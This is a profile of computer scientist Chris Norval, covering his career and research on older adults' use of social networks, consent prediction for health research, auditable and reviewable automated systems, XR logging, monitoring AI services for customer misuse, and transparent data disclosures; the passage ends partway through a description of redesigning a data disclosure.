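# Chris Norval: Career and Research on Accountable Technology

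## Education, posts and the Cambridge group

Chris Norval is a computer scientist who lectures at the University of Aberdeen. He studies what people can find out about the computer systems that affect them, such as what a system did and who is responsible for it, and whether that information is useful to them. He trained in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computer systems and how to design systems that suit them. His early research was on older people and social networks. Since about 2018 he has mostly written about holding automated and connected technology to account, from AI services to smart home sensors.

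Norval's publication list at the University of Aberdeen has 19 entries, nearly all co-written. Most of the later ones came out of the Compliant and Accountable Systems group at the University of Cambridge, where computer scientists and lawyers work on the same projects. His Aberdeen staff biography lists his interests as the ethics of emerging technologies and the auditability of AI systems, meaning the ability to inspect how a system operates or has operated. It also lists data mining, experimental design and statistical testing, which he practised professionally before returning to research.

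### From Dundee to Aberdeen

None of Norval's published profiles lists a first degree. The earliest record found dates from May 2011, when he was already at the University of Dundee. *Purposeful Social Media for Support Communication Frameworks for Older Adults Requiring Care* (Norval, Arnott and colleagues, 2011), a paper from that month, examined social media as a means of support for older people. Two of his co-authors, John Arnott and Vicki Hanson, supervised his doctorate, according to his author page at The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. He completed the PhD in 2014 with a thesis, *Improving the Inclusivity of Older Adults on Social Networking Sites*, on why older adults used these sites less than younger adults and what designers could do about it.

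While still a student, Norval wrote about the subject for a general audience. In *Silver surfers forgotten in social media boom* (Norval, 2013), he cited an estimate by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, that 92% of internet users aged 16 to 24 had created a profile on a social networking site, compared with 25% of those over 65.

That article seems to be his only public commentary outside academic papers, and he has made no known public statement on AI policy or the wider risks of AI. The closest he comes is in a paper on smart homes, *A Room With an Overview*, where Norval and Singh (2024) count the EU's AI Act among the laws pushing companies to be more open about their technology. They suggest that a company that moves early might improve its reputation or gain an edge over its competitors.

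After his PhD, Norval left academia for two years to work as a data analyst in the games industry. None of the profiles names the company. He designed A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different groups of users and compare the results, and worked with the games' designers, arguing for decisions based on data. According to his profile at the St Andrews HCI Research Group, he also had a side project in which he tried out machine-learning algorithms on the kind of problem the company faced, untangling complicated relationships in data and predicting what would happen next.

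He returned to research in 2016 with a postdoctoral post at the University of St Andrews, where he worked with Tristan Henderson on predicting when social media users would consent to the use of their data in health research. The Compliant and Accountable Systems Group, which he joined next, says the post lasted a year.

Norval probably arrived in Cambridge in 2017 or 2018, though no profile gives the date. A one-year post that began in 2016 would have ended in 2017 at the latest, and the late-2018 journal version of a paper on decision provenance (records of the data and steps behind a decision, and of its effects) describes him as a postdoctoral researcher at Cambridge. By his own account, he led several projects there on auditing AI systems, the Internet of Things (physical devices with sensors or controls, connected to online services), and people's legal rights over their data.

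Norval moved to Aberdeen by the spring of 2024, and perhaps some months earlier. By May 2024, *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) listed him in Aberdeen's School of Natural and Computing Sciences. The January 2024 preprint of *A Room With an Overview* still gives his Cambridge address, but this is weak evidence that he was still there, since the journal had assigned the article its identifier in 2023 and the address may not have been updated afterwards. Older profiles are out of date, and The Conversation's page lists him at both Cambridge and St Andrews.

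Norval is now a Lecturer of Computer Science at the Joint Institute that the University of Aberdeen runs with South China Normal University. Aberdeen's *Our Team* page lists him among 25 academics there. The institute teaches artificial intelligence, computing science and business management, and Aberdeen staff travel to the Chinese campus to teach. The courses Norval teaches are not public, as the teaching section of his profile is blank. He is accepting doctoral students in computing science.

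He continued to work with Cambridge after the move. *Rights Out of Sight* (Hudig, Mandalari and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper on smart devices and data rights, has six authors, including Norval and two people from his old group.

### A group of computer scientists and lawyers

Jatinder Singh leads the Compliant and Accountable Systems group. In his profile at RC-Trust, a German research centre where he now holds a chair, he writes that the group looks for ways to design and build technology that complies with the law, and tries to help lawmakers and regulators better understand how the technology works. His newer page at the University of Cambridge describes the same mix of law and computing but emphasises AI, with the aim of making it responsible, safe and accountable.

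In "Internet of Stings", Singh's group and Imperial College London combined technical and legal research. They monitored network traffic to investigate where household devices send data and whether users can block the leaks. They also examined the legal implications for the companies responsible. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, funded the project.

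Norval joined the Cambridge group by a different route, through the Microsoft Cloud Computing Research Centre. This was a "virtual" centre run jointly by existing teams of computer scientists at Cambridge and lawyers at Queen Mary University of London. Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP) dates the research centre's launch to April 2014. Its leaders were Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, and Christopher Millard, a professor of privacy and information law at Queen Mary.

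The two teams had spent about five years working on cloud computing separately. Queen Mary University of London's *Launch of the Microsoft Cloud Computing Research Centre* explains that they had come to think some of the most important problems needed both technical and legal skills. Their first topic was the "EU-cloud", a set of computing services confined to one jurisdiction, which some people had proposed. Whether it could be built depends on network design and on controlling where information flows, while its usefulness depends on which country's law applies to the data and on the rules for sending it abroad.

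Microsoft's support was initially meant to last three years, until the spring of 2017, before or around the time Norval arrived. It evidently lasted longer, because his 2018 and 2024 papers both list Microsoft funding received through the centre. Both also list the same two grants from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the main British public funder in the field, or its parent body. The 2024 paper also lists support from the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI.

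The group also received funding outside Norval's own projects. The insurer Aviva funded the group's research on fairness in machine learning and the doctorate of one member, Michelle Seng Ah Lee. Microsoft's support is the most important to note because the company sells the kind of cloud and AI services that some of Norval's papers examine. The papers disclose the support in their acknowledgements.

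### The collaborators

Singh is Norval's most frequent co-author. He has a doctorate in distributed systems and security from Cambridge, has studied some law, and once ran a medical IT start-up. Much of his commercial work was for hospitals and courts, which have strict rules about who may see which records. He is now a professor at the University of Duisburg-Essen, in the Research Centre for Trustworthy Data Science and Security (RC-Trust). He is also still a research professor at Cambridge, and the group spans both universities.

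The best source for the other members is the group's own team page, but it is undated and still lists Norval, so the posts it gives may be out of date.

Two of the members are lawyers. Jennifer Cobbe wrote her doctorate at Queen's University Belfast on the use of machine learning in internet surveillance by companies and states. The team page lists her as a researcher and affiliated lecturer at Cambridge. Heleen Janssen holds the same two titles and also has an appointment at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law. After completing a doctorate in law at Maastricht in 2003, she spent 14 years at the Dutch Ministry of the Interior as a policy adviser and drafter of legislation before returning to research. She studies the infrastructure that stores and shares personal data, including "personal data stores", which Norval's publication list also covers.

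Richard Cloete, on the computing side of the group, worked in industry on web development and aviation, among other things, before a doctorate on cloud visualisation systems. At Cambridge he turned to extended reality (XR), which covers virtual, augmented and mixed reality, and the compliance and accountability problems it raises. He is also listed as a research assistant on the *About the Project* page of RAInS, a project on auditing intelligent systems. RAInS brings together Singh's group, Oxford and Aberdeen, so it also linked the group to Norval's present university.

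Seyyed Ahmad Javadi was a postdoctoral researcher in the group from July 2019 to December 2020. He is now an assistant professor at Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran.

Anna Ida Hudig has degrees in both law and artificial intelligence from Amsterdam. The team page lists her as a research associate on an ICO-funded project that checks whether consumer devices behave as data protection law requires. That work led to a first paper with Norval, *Data rights in the consumer Internet of Things* (Hudig, Norval and Singh, 2023), and then to *Rights Out of Sight* in 2025. Bianca Schor, the first author of *Mind The Gap*, works in HCI, as Norval does. She came to the field through a master's degree in the history of art and a technology start-up in France.

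### Accountability and the GDPR

Everything Norval wrote with these co-authors draws on two ideas from law. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) explains both most clearly.

Accountability means establishing who is responsible for an outcome, and who owes whom an explanation or remedy. The responsible party is always a person or an organisation. A machine cannot owe anyone an apology or compensation, so a company answers for its automated systems much as it does for its staff. It may have to answer to a customer, another company further along the chain, a regulator or a court, and the obligation may come from a statute, a contract or the general law of liability.

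Singh and colleagues point out that the law usually demands a plainer kind of transparency: which organisations are involved, what is broadly happening to the data, and what the risks are. Being accountable in this sense does not necessarily mean publishing source code. Computer scientists had put most of their effort into explaining the algorithm, but a lawyer trying to work out whom to sue may get more from a list of the companies that handled the data. The three authors present their approach as a complement to explanations of algorithms.

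The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU law that sets duties for organisations that process personal data. A "controller" decides why and how to process the data, and a "processor" handles it on the controller's behalf. For example, a shop that keeps records of its customers is a controller, the cloud company that stores those records is normally a processor, and the customers are "data subjects". The law also applies to organisations outside the EU when they process the data of people inside it.

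Controllers must follow the rules and be able to show that they do. Under "purpose limitation", they must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and may not use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. They must also build data protection into their systems from the start. Individuals have the right to ask for a copy of their data, to object to further processing and, in some circumstances, to have the data erased.

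The GDPR allows organisations to fully automate decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone only on a few grounds. Many people also read into the law a "right to an explanation" of such decisions. Legal scholars disagree about how far that right extends and how useful it is, and Singh and colleagues keep the phrase in quotation marks.

A regulator can fine an organisation up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. It can also ban the processing, which could be worse than the fine for a business that depends on data.

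All these duties depend on a controller knowing where its data came from and where it went next. Singh and colleagues argue that in a chain of connected systems with several owners, this knowledge tends to be lost at each boundary between organisations. A company may then find it difficult, or even impossible, to meet its obligations, however willing it is.

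## Early research on older users and consent

Norval began by asking why so few older people used social networking sites. The number of Facebook users over 65 more than doubled during 2010, to 12.5 million, but they made up only about 2% of the total. Norval, Arnott and colleagues (2011) gave those figures in the slides for *Purposeful Social Media for Support* and quoted older people from previous studies who did not see the point of joining. One said, "I really can't see where I can fit into this." The quote came from *Designing social networking sites for older adults* (Gibson, Moncur and colleagues, 2010), a study that Norval's supervisor John Arnott co-wrote, which used interviews, focus groups and hands-on demonstrations.

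Norval and his co-authors thought a social networking site with a clear purpose might attract more older people, and suggested care as that purpose. Telecare systems already sent carers information about patients at home. In *Purposeful social media as support platform*, they proposed adding a secure social network to these systems so that carers could keep in touch with patients and offer emotional support. For his doctorate, Norval instead studied how to change ordinary social networking sites.

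### From focus groups to a redesigned site

For his thesis, Norval first ran focus groups in which older adults discussed what they liked and disliked about social networking sites. He then analysed the transcripts using a method based on thematic analysis, a common way of finding patterns in what people say. The researcher labels each relevant passage with a short "code", groups similar codes into themes, and works out what the themes mean for the research question.

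For example, another study, *Guidelines for Designing Social Networking Sites for older Adults* (Ghenai, Ayeni and colleagues, 2023), quotes an older person who wondered how to be sure that only the intended recipient would see a message on Facebook. A researcher might code this as "unsure who can see messages" and group it with similar remarks under privacy. The researcher might then recommend that the site show who will see a message before the user sends it.

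Norval found that the main barriers were worries about privacy and security, a lack of skill, and negative preconceptions about the sites. In his 2013 article for The Conversation, he added that many older people had consciously decided not to join. The changes he was then testing included keeping profiles private by default, doing more to reassure users about security, and making it simple to report bad behaviour. Ghenai and colleagues credit his later conference paper with more specific advice, such as using suitable text sizes, removing adverts and reminder bars, and always telling users what they are doing on the site.

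Norval asked older adults whether they agreed with the recommendations. He also built a replica of a popular social networking site that could load either a control interface or one that followed his recommendations, and 25 older adults carried out tasks on the two versions. Norval, Arnott and Hanson (2014) presented the work in *What's on your mind?* at CHI, the leading HCI conference.

According to Norval's summary at The Conversation, the modified version received a statistically higher usability score, and participants completed more of the tasks with it and preferred it more often. The summary does not give the size of the differences.

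A sample of 25 can reveal a large difference between two designs, especially when the same people try both. Suppose 18 of the 25 had preferred the new version. If the two were equally popular, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. But even if the 25 were a random sample of older people, the result would fit a true preference rate among older people anywhere from about 50% to 88%. The comparison also tested the recommendations as a package, so it cannot show which of them helped. And it provides little evidence about whether anyone would join a real site, which depends heavily on whether their family and friends are there.

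In the thesis, Norval then checked how closely the mainstream sites of the time followed the recommendations, and suggested design features for a new site. He described his list as the first set of evaluated recommendations for making social networking sites more inclusive of older adults. He also thought other researchers could reuse the method for other groups, or for other technologies that people avoid because of their opinions about them.

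### What later studies found

Ghenai and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of this kind, including Norval's. They rated the quality of 21 as good and four as fair, but found that most had small samples of fairly similar people. Many of the studies also used prototypes that were not connected to the participants' real social networks, which makes it hard to apply the results to other sites. The review lists Norval's paper as a qualitative study of 15 people aged 60 or over, but the paper's abstract reports 25 in the comparison. The 15 may have taken part in an earlier stage.

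The studies agree on many points. Ten of them discuss font choice or text size. The review attributes the case for privacy by default to a 2017 American study, which suggests that other researchers reached one of Norval's recommendations independently. But Ghenai and colleagues say the recommendations have not yet led to better products, and they cite research showing that social media platforms have become less accessible over time. They say this is partly because the advice is scattered across many papers, which few developers would have time to collect.

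Later experiments also give the recommendations some support. In *EasiSocial* (Boyd, Bond and colleagues, 2018), nine people aged 69 to 80 had a significantly easier time with a simplified Facebook interface, though that sample is even smaller than Norval's. An experiment republished in HackerNoon's *Exploring differences in privacy concerns and tagging behavior among older and younger adults* bears more directly on default settings. The default significantly affected people's decisions about tagging on Facebook, while their stated privacy concerns did not, and older adults were more likely than younger ones to keep the default. If that holds for privacy settings generally, making profiles private by default would protect many people who would never change the setting themselves.

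### Predicting consent to health research

At St Andrews, Norval turned to studying people who already used social media and whose posts interested health researchers. Studies had used such posts to predict depression and track flu outbreaks, often without telling the people who wrote them. In *Contextual Consent*, Norval and Henderson (2017) cite an estimate that only about 5% of papers using social media data described how the researchers had obtained consent. They also describe Samaritans Radar, an app that scanned the tweets of a user's contacts for signs of suicidal thoughts. The well-intentioned app closed within days of its launch after Twitter users objected to the intrusion on their privacy.

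Researchers usually ask for consent once, at the start of a study. This "broad" consent gives people little control over how their data is used later. Under "dynamic" consent, they can decide which data to release for which purpose and change their minds, but being asked so often may tire them and lead them to quit.

Tristan Henderson and a colleague, Luke Hutton, had already tried a compromise. In *I Didn't Sign Up for This!* (2015), they started from "contextual integrity", Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information is appropriate if it respects the norms of its context. Their system asked participants whether they would share particular items, and compared their answers with everyone else's. If someone's answers followed the usual pattern, the system began to decide for them; otherwise it kept asking.

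With funding from the Wellcome Trust, Norval and Henderson wanted to know whether machine learning could do this for health research. They gave the example of a patient anxious about an upcoming procedure, who might seek support from other patients online but not want medical researchers to read the post. Someone reporting a drug's side effects, however, might be glad for doctors to see it. Because even one unwanted disclosure could destroy trust in the system, they planned at first to have it suggest decisions for the user to approve.

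*Automating dynamic consent decisions for the processing of social media data* (Norval and Henderson, 2019) reports the resulting study. Norval and Henderson recruited 100 UK adults who used social media for health purposes, and 67 finished. Participants saw photos, albums, status updates, location check-ins and "liked" pages from their own Facebook profiles. For each item, they said whether it would be appropriate to share it with a particular hypothetical audience, either researchers, clinicians, members of a medical support group or the general public. Participants answered up to 100 questions each, making 4,660 decisions in total, and agreed to share 53.1% of the time.

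The researchers recorded only details about the posts and pictures, not their content. These details included the type of item, when the participant had published it and how many likes it had. This protected the participants' privacy but gave the model less information, so it could not distinguish a holiday photo from one taken in hospital.

The most useful predictor was how often a person had agreed to share before. To measure this, Norval and Henderson took a random fifth of each participant's answers and calculated how often that person had said yes, both overall and to each audience. They then discarded those answers to avoid using them twice. Adding the two rates raised McFadden's R², a measure of how well a model fits the data, from 0.061 to 0.286. The other inputs they kept were the type of item, the participant's level of education and their number of Facebook friends. A real system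 would need each new user to answer some questions before it could predict anything.

Norval and Henderson compared six algorithms, several of which performed about equally well. They chose naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each input as a separate piece of evidence, because it was the best at withholding what people had refused to share. It was right 76.5% of the time on a test group of 12 people. They then raised the confidence the model needed before sharing, since sharing something against a person's wishes is worse than holding back something they would have shared. They aimed to withhold about 95% of the items that people had refused to share.

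For the final test, they used another 12 people whose answers had played no part in building or choosing the model. The model correctly refused 97.0% of the requests that these participants had turned down, but correctly accepted only 32.7% of the ones they had accepted. Overall accuracy was 65.3%. These figures imply that the participants had accepted about half of the requests, so a system that refused everything would have been right about half the time. The cautious model had correctly accepted 52.5% of such requests in the earlier test group, which suggests that results could vary considerably between small groups.

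### A misleading score

Norval and Henderson also tried a version that used less personal data. Its only inputs were how often a person had agreed to share, overall and with the audience in question. With the same kind of caution built in, it seemed to do slightly better on the test group than the full model, recognising 57.0% of acceptances and wrongly sharing 6.9% of the items people had refused to share.

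Results for individual participants showed that the model hardly distinguished between a person's requests. It shared everything from people who had agreed to more than about 95% of requests and nothing from anyone else. If someone would accept 90 out of 100 requests, the model would refuse all 100 and get 90 of them wrong. If someone would accept 97, it would share all 100 items, including the three that person wanted to keep back.

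A health study based on this model would contain data only from people who share almost everything, so its findings might not apply to anyone else. The accuracy figures did not show this problem. Norval and Henderson presented the case as a warning against judging such systems by their scores alone.

### Reservations about inferring consent

Norval and Henderson argued that nobody should use a system that predicts consent without the participant's prior knowledge and informed permission. They envisioned people first agreeing to join a research databank and let software handle the individual requests. Collecting a stranger's posts on the guess that they would probably agree would not solve the ethical and legal problems. They also distinguished between predicting a decision and carrying it out, because a system can always ask the person to confirm.

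Their data also counted against the common argument that researchers can freely use public posts. Of the items for which Facebook supplied privacy settings, 15.4% were public, and participants refused to share these public items with researchers 35.7% of the time. Some refusals may have come from a misunderstanding, because in 31% of all refusals to share with researchers, participants said one reason was that the item was uninteresting. Norval and Henderson suggested that researchers should explain better what they do with such data.

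Recruitment was difficult too. The two researchers contacted 50 British medical support groups on Facebook. Fifteen replied, and nine agreed to pass on the invitation. Some groups refused because they wanted to protect their members or objected to the study's access to Facebook data. This was before the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, when the public learned that a personality-test app had harvested data from millions of Facebook profiles. Women made up 86.6% of the participants, and people who dislike taking part in research were missing. A model trained on volunteers may therefore work worst for the people most likely to refuse. The study also could not show how people's choices change over time, which the two researchers considered one of the most important open questions.

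Norval was at Cambridge by the time the paper appeared online in November 2019. It overlaps with his work there in discussing the GDPR's right to be informed and in citing *Decision Provenance* on the growing demand for ethical and accountable machine learning. He also continued to show prototypes to their intended users, as in his later design work with smart-home users.

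## Making automated systems open to audit

At Cambridge, Norval worked on the problem of identifying who is responsible when several organisations' systems pass data to one another and something goes wrong. A smart home might turn down the heating because of a temperature sensor from one company, a weather forecast from another and a machine-learning model that a third runs in the cloud. If the family wakes up to a freezing house, they may not know which company to complain to. The companies may not know either, because each tends to lose track of data that leaves its own system.

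Singh and colleagues describe how one bad sensor reading could cause disruption elsewhere in the chain, some time later, with no obvious link between the two. People may also connect devices in ways their designers never planned for. *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (Norval, Cobbe and Singh, 2021) gives the example of a temperature sensor that controls a building's climate and later begins to influence the health devices people wear.

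### Decision provenance

Scientists often keep "provenance" records of where their data came from and what they did to it, so that others can reproduce the results. Singh and colleagues proposed keeping similar records of automated decisions and their effects, which they called decision provenance. The records might include who supplied and received the data, how each system processed it, what settings were in force and what the staff did. The three authors compare this to tracking goods through a supply chain, which helps a manufacturer answer to regulators and customers for the materials in its products.

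Developers could use the records while building a system, for example to check whether a model's training data came from a biased or unsuitable source. Once the system is running, software could act on the records automatically. It could reject expired data or data that came through an unreliable company, or stop a model from processing data very different from its training data. It could also withhold a person's details from a model unless they had agreed to fully automated decisions.

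If something goes wrong, an investigator could follow the records back to the system where the problem began before examining its model or code in detail. The records might also clear a company of blame, which gives companies some reason to keep them.

There are two main ways to collect this information. Developers can build recording into each application, but this captures only what they thought to include. Or the operating system can observe data as it moves between programs. This misses less, but it produces huge, complicated records and can slow the system down. Neither method can capture what an employee was thinking, so someone may have to write that down. Singh and colleagues expected to need a mixture of methods, with common standards so that different organisations' records would fit together.

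Singh and colleagues did not build a system to keep such records. The hardest part may be trusting the records, because the company that keeps them could be at fault and so have a motive to omit or change things. Secure logs and outside verification would help, but the researchers treated the problem as unsolved, along with how long to keep the records and who should see them.

### Records of what organisations did

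An investigator can follow a trail of data to the right system and still not know why a company bought it or who was supposed to install the updates. Norval and colleagues therefore argued for reviewability, which means designing systems and organisations to keep the records needed to examine them as a whole. These records would include decision provenance and sources such as contracts, risk assessments, test results and notes on design decisions.

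The idea originated with Cobbe, Lee and Singh rather than Norval. Their 2021 paper, *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, developed it from English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. Courts applying this law generally review whether a body followed a proper process, not whether it reached the right answer. For example, decision-makers must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. To apply that rule to an algorithm, a reviewer could look at which factors the designers chose, what data they trained the model on and what information someone entered for the decision in question. The reviewer would not need to understand the model's inner workings.

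Norval's chapter also uses that paper's four tests for a useful record. The information should be relevant to the kind of accountability involved, accurate, proportionate to the transparency required and comprehensible to whoever receives it. A court deciding who should pay for an injury needs different information from an engineer fixing a bug, so one set of logs is unlikely to suit both.

The tests can conflict. "Accurate" includes complete, which favours recording more, while "proportionate" favours recording less, and nobody knows in advance which failure an investigator will have to explain. Cobbe and colleagues warn against recording everything as a precaution, because that would threaten people's privacy and could bury important facts under irrelevant ones, which a company might do on purpose.

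They also point out that accountability requires someone who can question the account and impose consequences. Good records change little if the people who receive them have no power to act on them. In Norval and colleagues' example of reviewability, a regulator has already appointed an investigator, and all the companies answer the investigator's questions.

### A road accident in a smart city

In the fictional example, a car hits a pedestrian at a busy set of traffic lights, and the ambulance takes a long time to arrive. The pedestrian says the driver ran a red light. A witness noticed that the street lights were unusually dim, and the ambulance driver recalls being in the area shortly before the accident and then being sent elsewhere.

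The investigator begins with the car. Its manufacturer, CarNet, sells vehicles that warn each other of hazards and brake automatically, so the driver assumes the pedestrian stepped out suddenly. But the car's camera footage shows the light was red, and the car's logs show the software detected neither the light nor the pedestrian. The software relied on an object-recognition model from another company, CloudVision, and the copy in the car was seven months old.

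CloudVision's test records show that the model performed badly in low light. A recent update had improved its performance, but CarNet left drivers to install updates themselves. CloudVision can produce a contract requiring regular updates and evidence that it had discussed the low-light problem with CarNet. The car's logs alone would have shown that it was running the old model, but the investigator needs the contract and the update policy to see why CarNet is partly responsible.

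The dim street lights involve a different set of companies. SmartLight runs the lights and dims them when a street is empty, using information from a mapping service called CloudMap. A faulty CloudMap update had made the crowded street look deserted. SmartLight had no second source of information and no plan for errors in the map.

EmergenSolutions, which positions the city's ambulances, used the same map. It also used data from CarNet, which indicated that few people were in the area, and past emergency calls, which gave no reason to expect trouble there. Staff were supposed to adjust the system for large events, but they had not done so for several weeks, and nobody had added the sports event the pedestrian was walking to. If they had followed the procedure, an ambulance would have been closer.

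Norval and colleagues show how the records can be used to identify separate failures at CarNet, CloudMap and EmergenSolutions. A court or regulator could then consider these failures, and the companies could make changes, such as having cars check for updates every night. Norval and colleagues do not assign legal liability, and they accept that the driver may also have been at fault.

CloudMap's error may also have affected CarNet's data, though the chapter does not draw this link. The error left the street dark, and CarNet's vehicles had trouble detecting pedestrians in the dark. If CarNet's pedestrian count came from those vehicles' cameras, the error could have corrupted two of the three sources EmergenSolutions relied on. The company believed it had backups, and only records spanning several organisations could have revealed that its sources might fail together.

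This case favours reviewability, because almost every company kept good records and handed them over. Norval and colleagues acknowledge that real companies may see such records as a burden, since others could use the records as evidence against them. They also describe collecting this information as a form of surveillance and call for controls on who can see it. They still think organisations should start with whatever records they can keep, because even a purely internal review can help a company find faults and show that it is following the law.

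### What logging costs an XR app

Extended reality (XR) adds the user's surroundings to the chain. An app may combine camera images, sensor readings and data from a remote server to display labels or directions over the user's view of the street. If the user falls down an open manhole, a label may have covered it, the GPS may have been badly calibrated, or the user may not have been looking.

In *A call for auditable Virtual, Augmented and Mixed Reality*, Cloete, Norval and Singh (2020) argued that developers should make these systems, known collectively as XR, auditable by recording how people use them, how they operate and how their components interact. They also surveyed people working on emerging technologies about what data they record, why, and with which tools, and analysed the answers from those who worked on XR. The follow-up paper, *Auditable Augmented/Mixed/Virtual Reality* (Cloete,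 Norval and Singh, 2021), reported that few developers considered audit in this broad sense, and that those who did often had to build their own tools.

For that paper, the three researchers built Droiditor, an open-source toolkit for Android. It can record the screen, the camera, sound, sensor readings, network connections and the user's actions. Developers choose what to capture and how often, and can change the settings while the app is running. For example, they might record more when a situation becomes risky, or less when the battery is low.

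To measure Droiditor's overhead, the researchers added it to HelloAR, a sample augmented-reality app from Google. They ran the app on a Samsung tablet for a minute at a time and repeated each experiment 20 times. With all of Droiditor's features on except continuous screenshots, the app still ran at close to the tablet's maximum of 60 frames per second and used about 15% more current. Storage was a bigger problem, because the logs took up 1.3 to 1.4 gigabytes a minute. They would have filled the tablet in about 45 minutes, while the battery would have lasted about 140 minutes.

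Screenshots used far more resources. Capturing every frame used about 6.3 gigabytes a minute, tripled the load on the processor and increased the current by about 50%. The frame rate fell to about 48 per second, although the researchers did not notice the difference when they tried the app themselves.

Developers can reduce the storage and energy that screenshots require by accepting less detail. Heavy compression shrank each screenshot from about 1.8 megabytes to 74 kilobytes and reduced energy use by about 23%, but it made the pictures worse. Taking screenshots less often also helped. Sending them straight to another computer saved space on the tablet and used less energy, but it required about 70 megabytes a second over a local wireless network, which would not be feasible in many places where people use mobile devices.

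These results come from one app on one stationary tablet, and the one-minute runs were too short to reveal problems that build up over time, such as overheating. They do show that recording everything on a device like this is impractical for more than a short session. Cloete and colleagues also warn that logging could cause an accident. A slower display can make users feel sick or show labels in the wrong place, and a flat battery could strand someone in the middle of a dangerous task.

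Droiditor's recordings also raise privacy concerns, because they may include passwords, the inside of someone's home or passers-by. Android asks the user for permission before it lets the app record the screen or monitor the network, but passers-by get no such choice. The researchers therefore tried a filter that finds faces and blocks them out before saving the image. For screenshots, the filter increased processor use by about 42% and energy use by about 12% on average, though the app still ran reasonably well.

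Blocking out faces also destroys evidence, because an auditor checking whether a system works worse for some groups of people may need to see who was in the picture. Cloete and colleagues cite a court case that raised this difficulty. The right balance between privacy and evidence depends on the app. An auditor of XR surgery might need every frame, while an occasional sample may be enough for an educational app.

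Droiditor leaves that choice to developers. The group's next XR paper, *Navigating the Audit Landscape* (Norval, Cloete and Singh, 2023), offers them a framework for developing transparent and auditable XR. It was presented at FAccT, a leading conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

### Looking for misuse of AI services

An AI service is a ready-made AI model that customers send data to over the internet. Because the provider has done the difficult work, anyone, including people with bad intentions, can add face recognition or speech to a product with a few clicks. *Monitoring AI Services for Misuse*, a 2021 conference paper by Javadi, Norval and colleagues, cites a fraud in which criminals used AI software to imitate a chief executive's voice and demand a transfer of €220,000.

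The four authors, who also included Cloete and Singh, wanted providers to watch for misuse indicators, which are patterns in a customer's use of an AI service that suggest the provider should investigate. Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020) had set out the idea a year earlier, without Norval, in *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'*. One of their examples was a customer who analyses a large number of different faces, which could mean surveillance of a population. They also suggested comparing a customer's use of several services. For instance, someone who searches the same images for both faces and placards might be monitoring a protest.

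The 2021 paper added a taxonomy of what a provider should consider when designing an indicator. It begins with the information the indicator needs. Metadata, such as the number and timing of requests, may be enough, or the provider may have to examine the images themselves, which is more intrusive.

In the next stage, analysis, the provider can look for a known warning sign or for unusual behaviour more generally, and it can examine one customer or compare many. It should also ask how well the indicator works and how easily a customer could evade it, for example by spreading its images over several accounts. Comparing accounts could reveal this, but the provider would then have to inspect the data of more innocent customers. Finally, the taxonomy covers how long the provider keeps its records and how sensitive they are.

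Javadi, Norval and their co-authors tested the surveillance example. A provider can easily count how many images a customer sends, but a thousand images could show a thousand people or one person a thousand times. Face-recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers called an encoding, and two pictures of the same person usually produce similar encodings. A clustering algorithm can then group similar encodings together. If each group corresponds to one person, the provider can count the people by counting the groups, without knowing anyone's name.

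When the researchers plotted the encodings, each person's pictures lay close together, and they concluded that clustering was a promising way to estimate the number of different faces. The estimate would be too high if the algorithm split one person's pictures into two groups, perhaps because of poor lighting, and too low if it merged two people who look alike. The researchers also clustered customers by how they used a service, which revealed common patterns and customers who fit none of them.

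Neither result would prove misuse. Software for wedding photographers also processes many faces, and a customer may be unusual because it has a new kind of product. An indicator can only help the provider decide which customers to investigate, and the provider must then be willing to question a paying customer. Counting faces also intrudes on privacy, since the provider has to analyse pictures of people who may never have heard of it.

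Law and industry have since moved in a similar direction. The EU's AI Act was only a proposal when Cloete and colleagues cited its record-keeping duties in 2021. The version that became law in 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically, but this duty applies to each system separately and does not by itself create a shared trail across organisations. To address misuse, RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains* recommends recording what AI models and agents do and analysing the records for suspicious patterns, which is much like the Cambridge group's advice. Large AI companies now do some of this monitoring and ban customers they catch misusing their systems. There is no evidence that any of this drew on Norval's papers.

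## Giving people information they can use

Much of Norval's later work is about meaningful transparency, which means giving people information in a form they can understand and act on. Records like those in the road accident example would help an investigator, but few people could use them to find out why their smart TV shows them gardening adverts. A company can give someone all the data it holds on them, and that person may still learn nothing from it. Sending more data can even make the important parts harder to find, a problem researchers call the "transparency paradox".

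### Treating disclosures as interfaces

When someone asks a company for their personal data, the GDPR requires the company to explain, among other things, why it uses the data and who has received it. The answer must be concise, intelligible and in plain language.

For *Disclosure by Design* (2022), Norval, Cornelius and colleagues used 20 popular services for a while, then obtained their data from each to see what companies send. Most sent several files in formats meant for software. Times often appeared as UNIX timestamps, which count the seconds since the start of 1970, and one entry read "distance: 5008" with no unit.

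The four authors argued that companies should treat a disclosure as a user interface, which means finding out what its readers need, designing it to meet those needs and testing it with them. Many companies already do this for their apps and websites, so they have the skills. The authors thought this was urgent because people come to accept bad documents as normal, as they had with privacy policies.

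They did not want attractive pages to replace the raw data. A company could use design to steer readers away from awkward facts, and an expert with the original files might notice.

### Redesigning one disclosure

To show what they meant, Norval and colleagues used Document Engineering, an established method for working out what a document should contain and how to structure it. Organisations have mostly used it to turn documents that people read into formats that computers can exchange, but the researchers did the reverse. Their example was an invented exercise app that records workouts, streams music and uses the data to guess things about its users, such as their diet and health, for advertising.

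The method has six steps. The designer first asks who will read the disclosure, what they want from it and what the law requires. The designer then surveys the data involved. The researchers found 16 categories in the real disclosures, from purchases and private messages to guesses about the user. In the third step, they examined the files and found that companies often separated related data. An exercise session might be in one file and its GPS coordinates in another, and joining them took technical skill.

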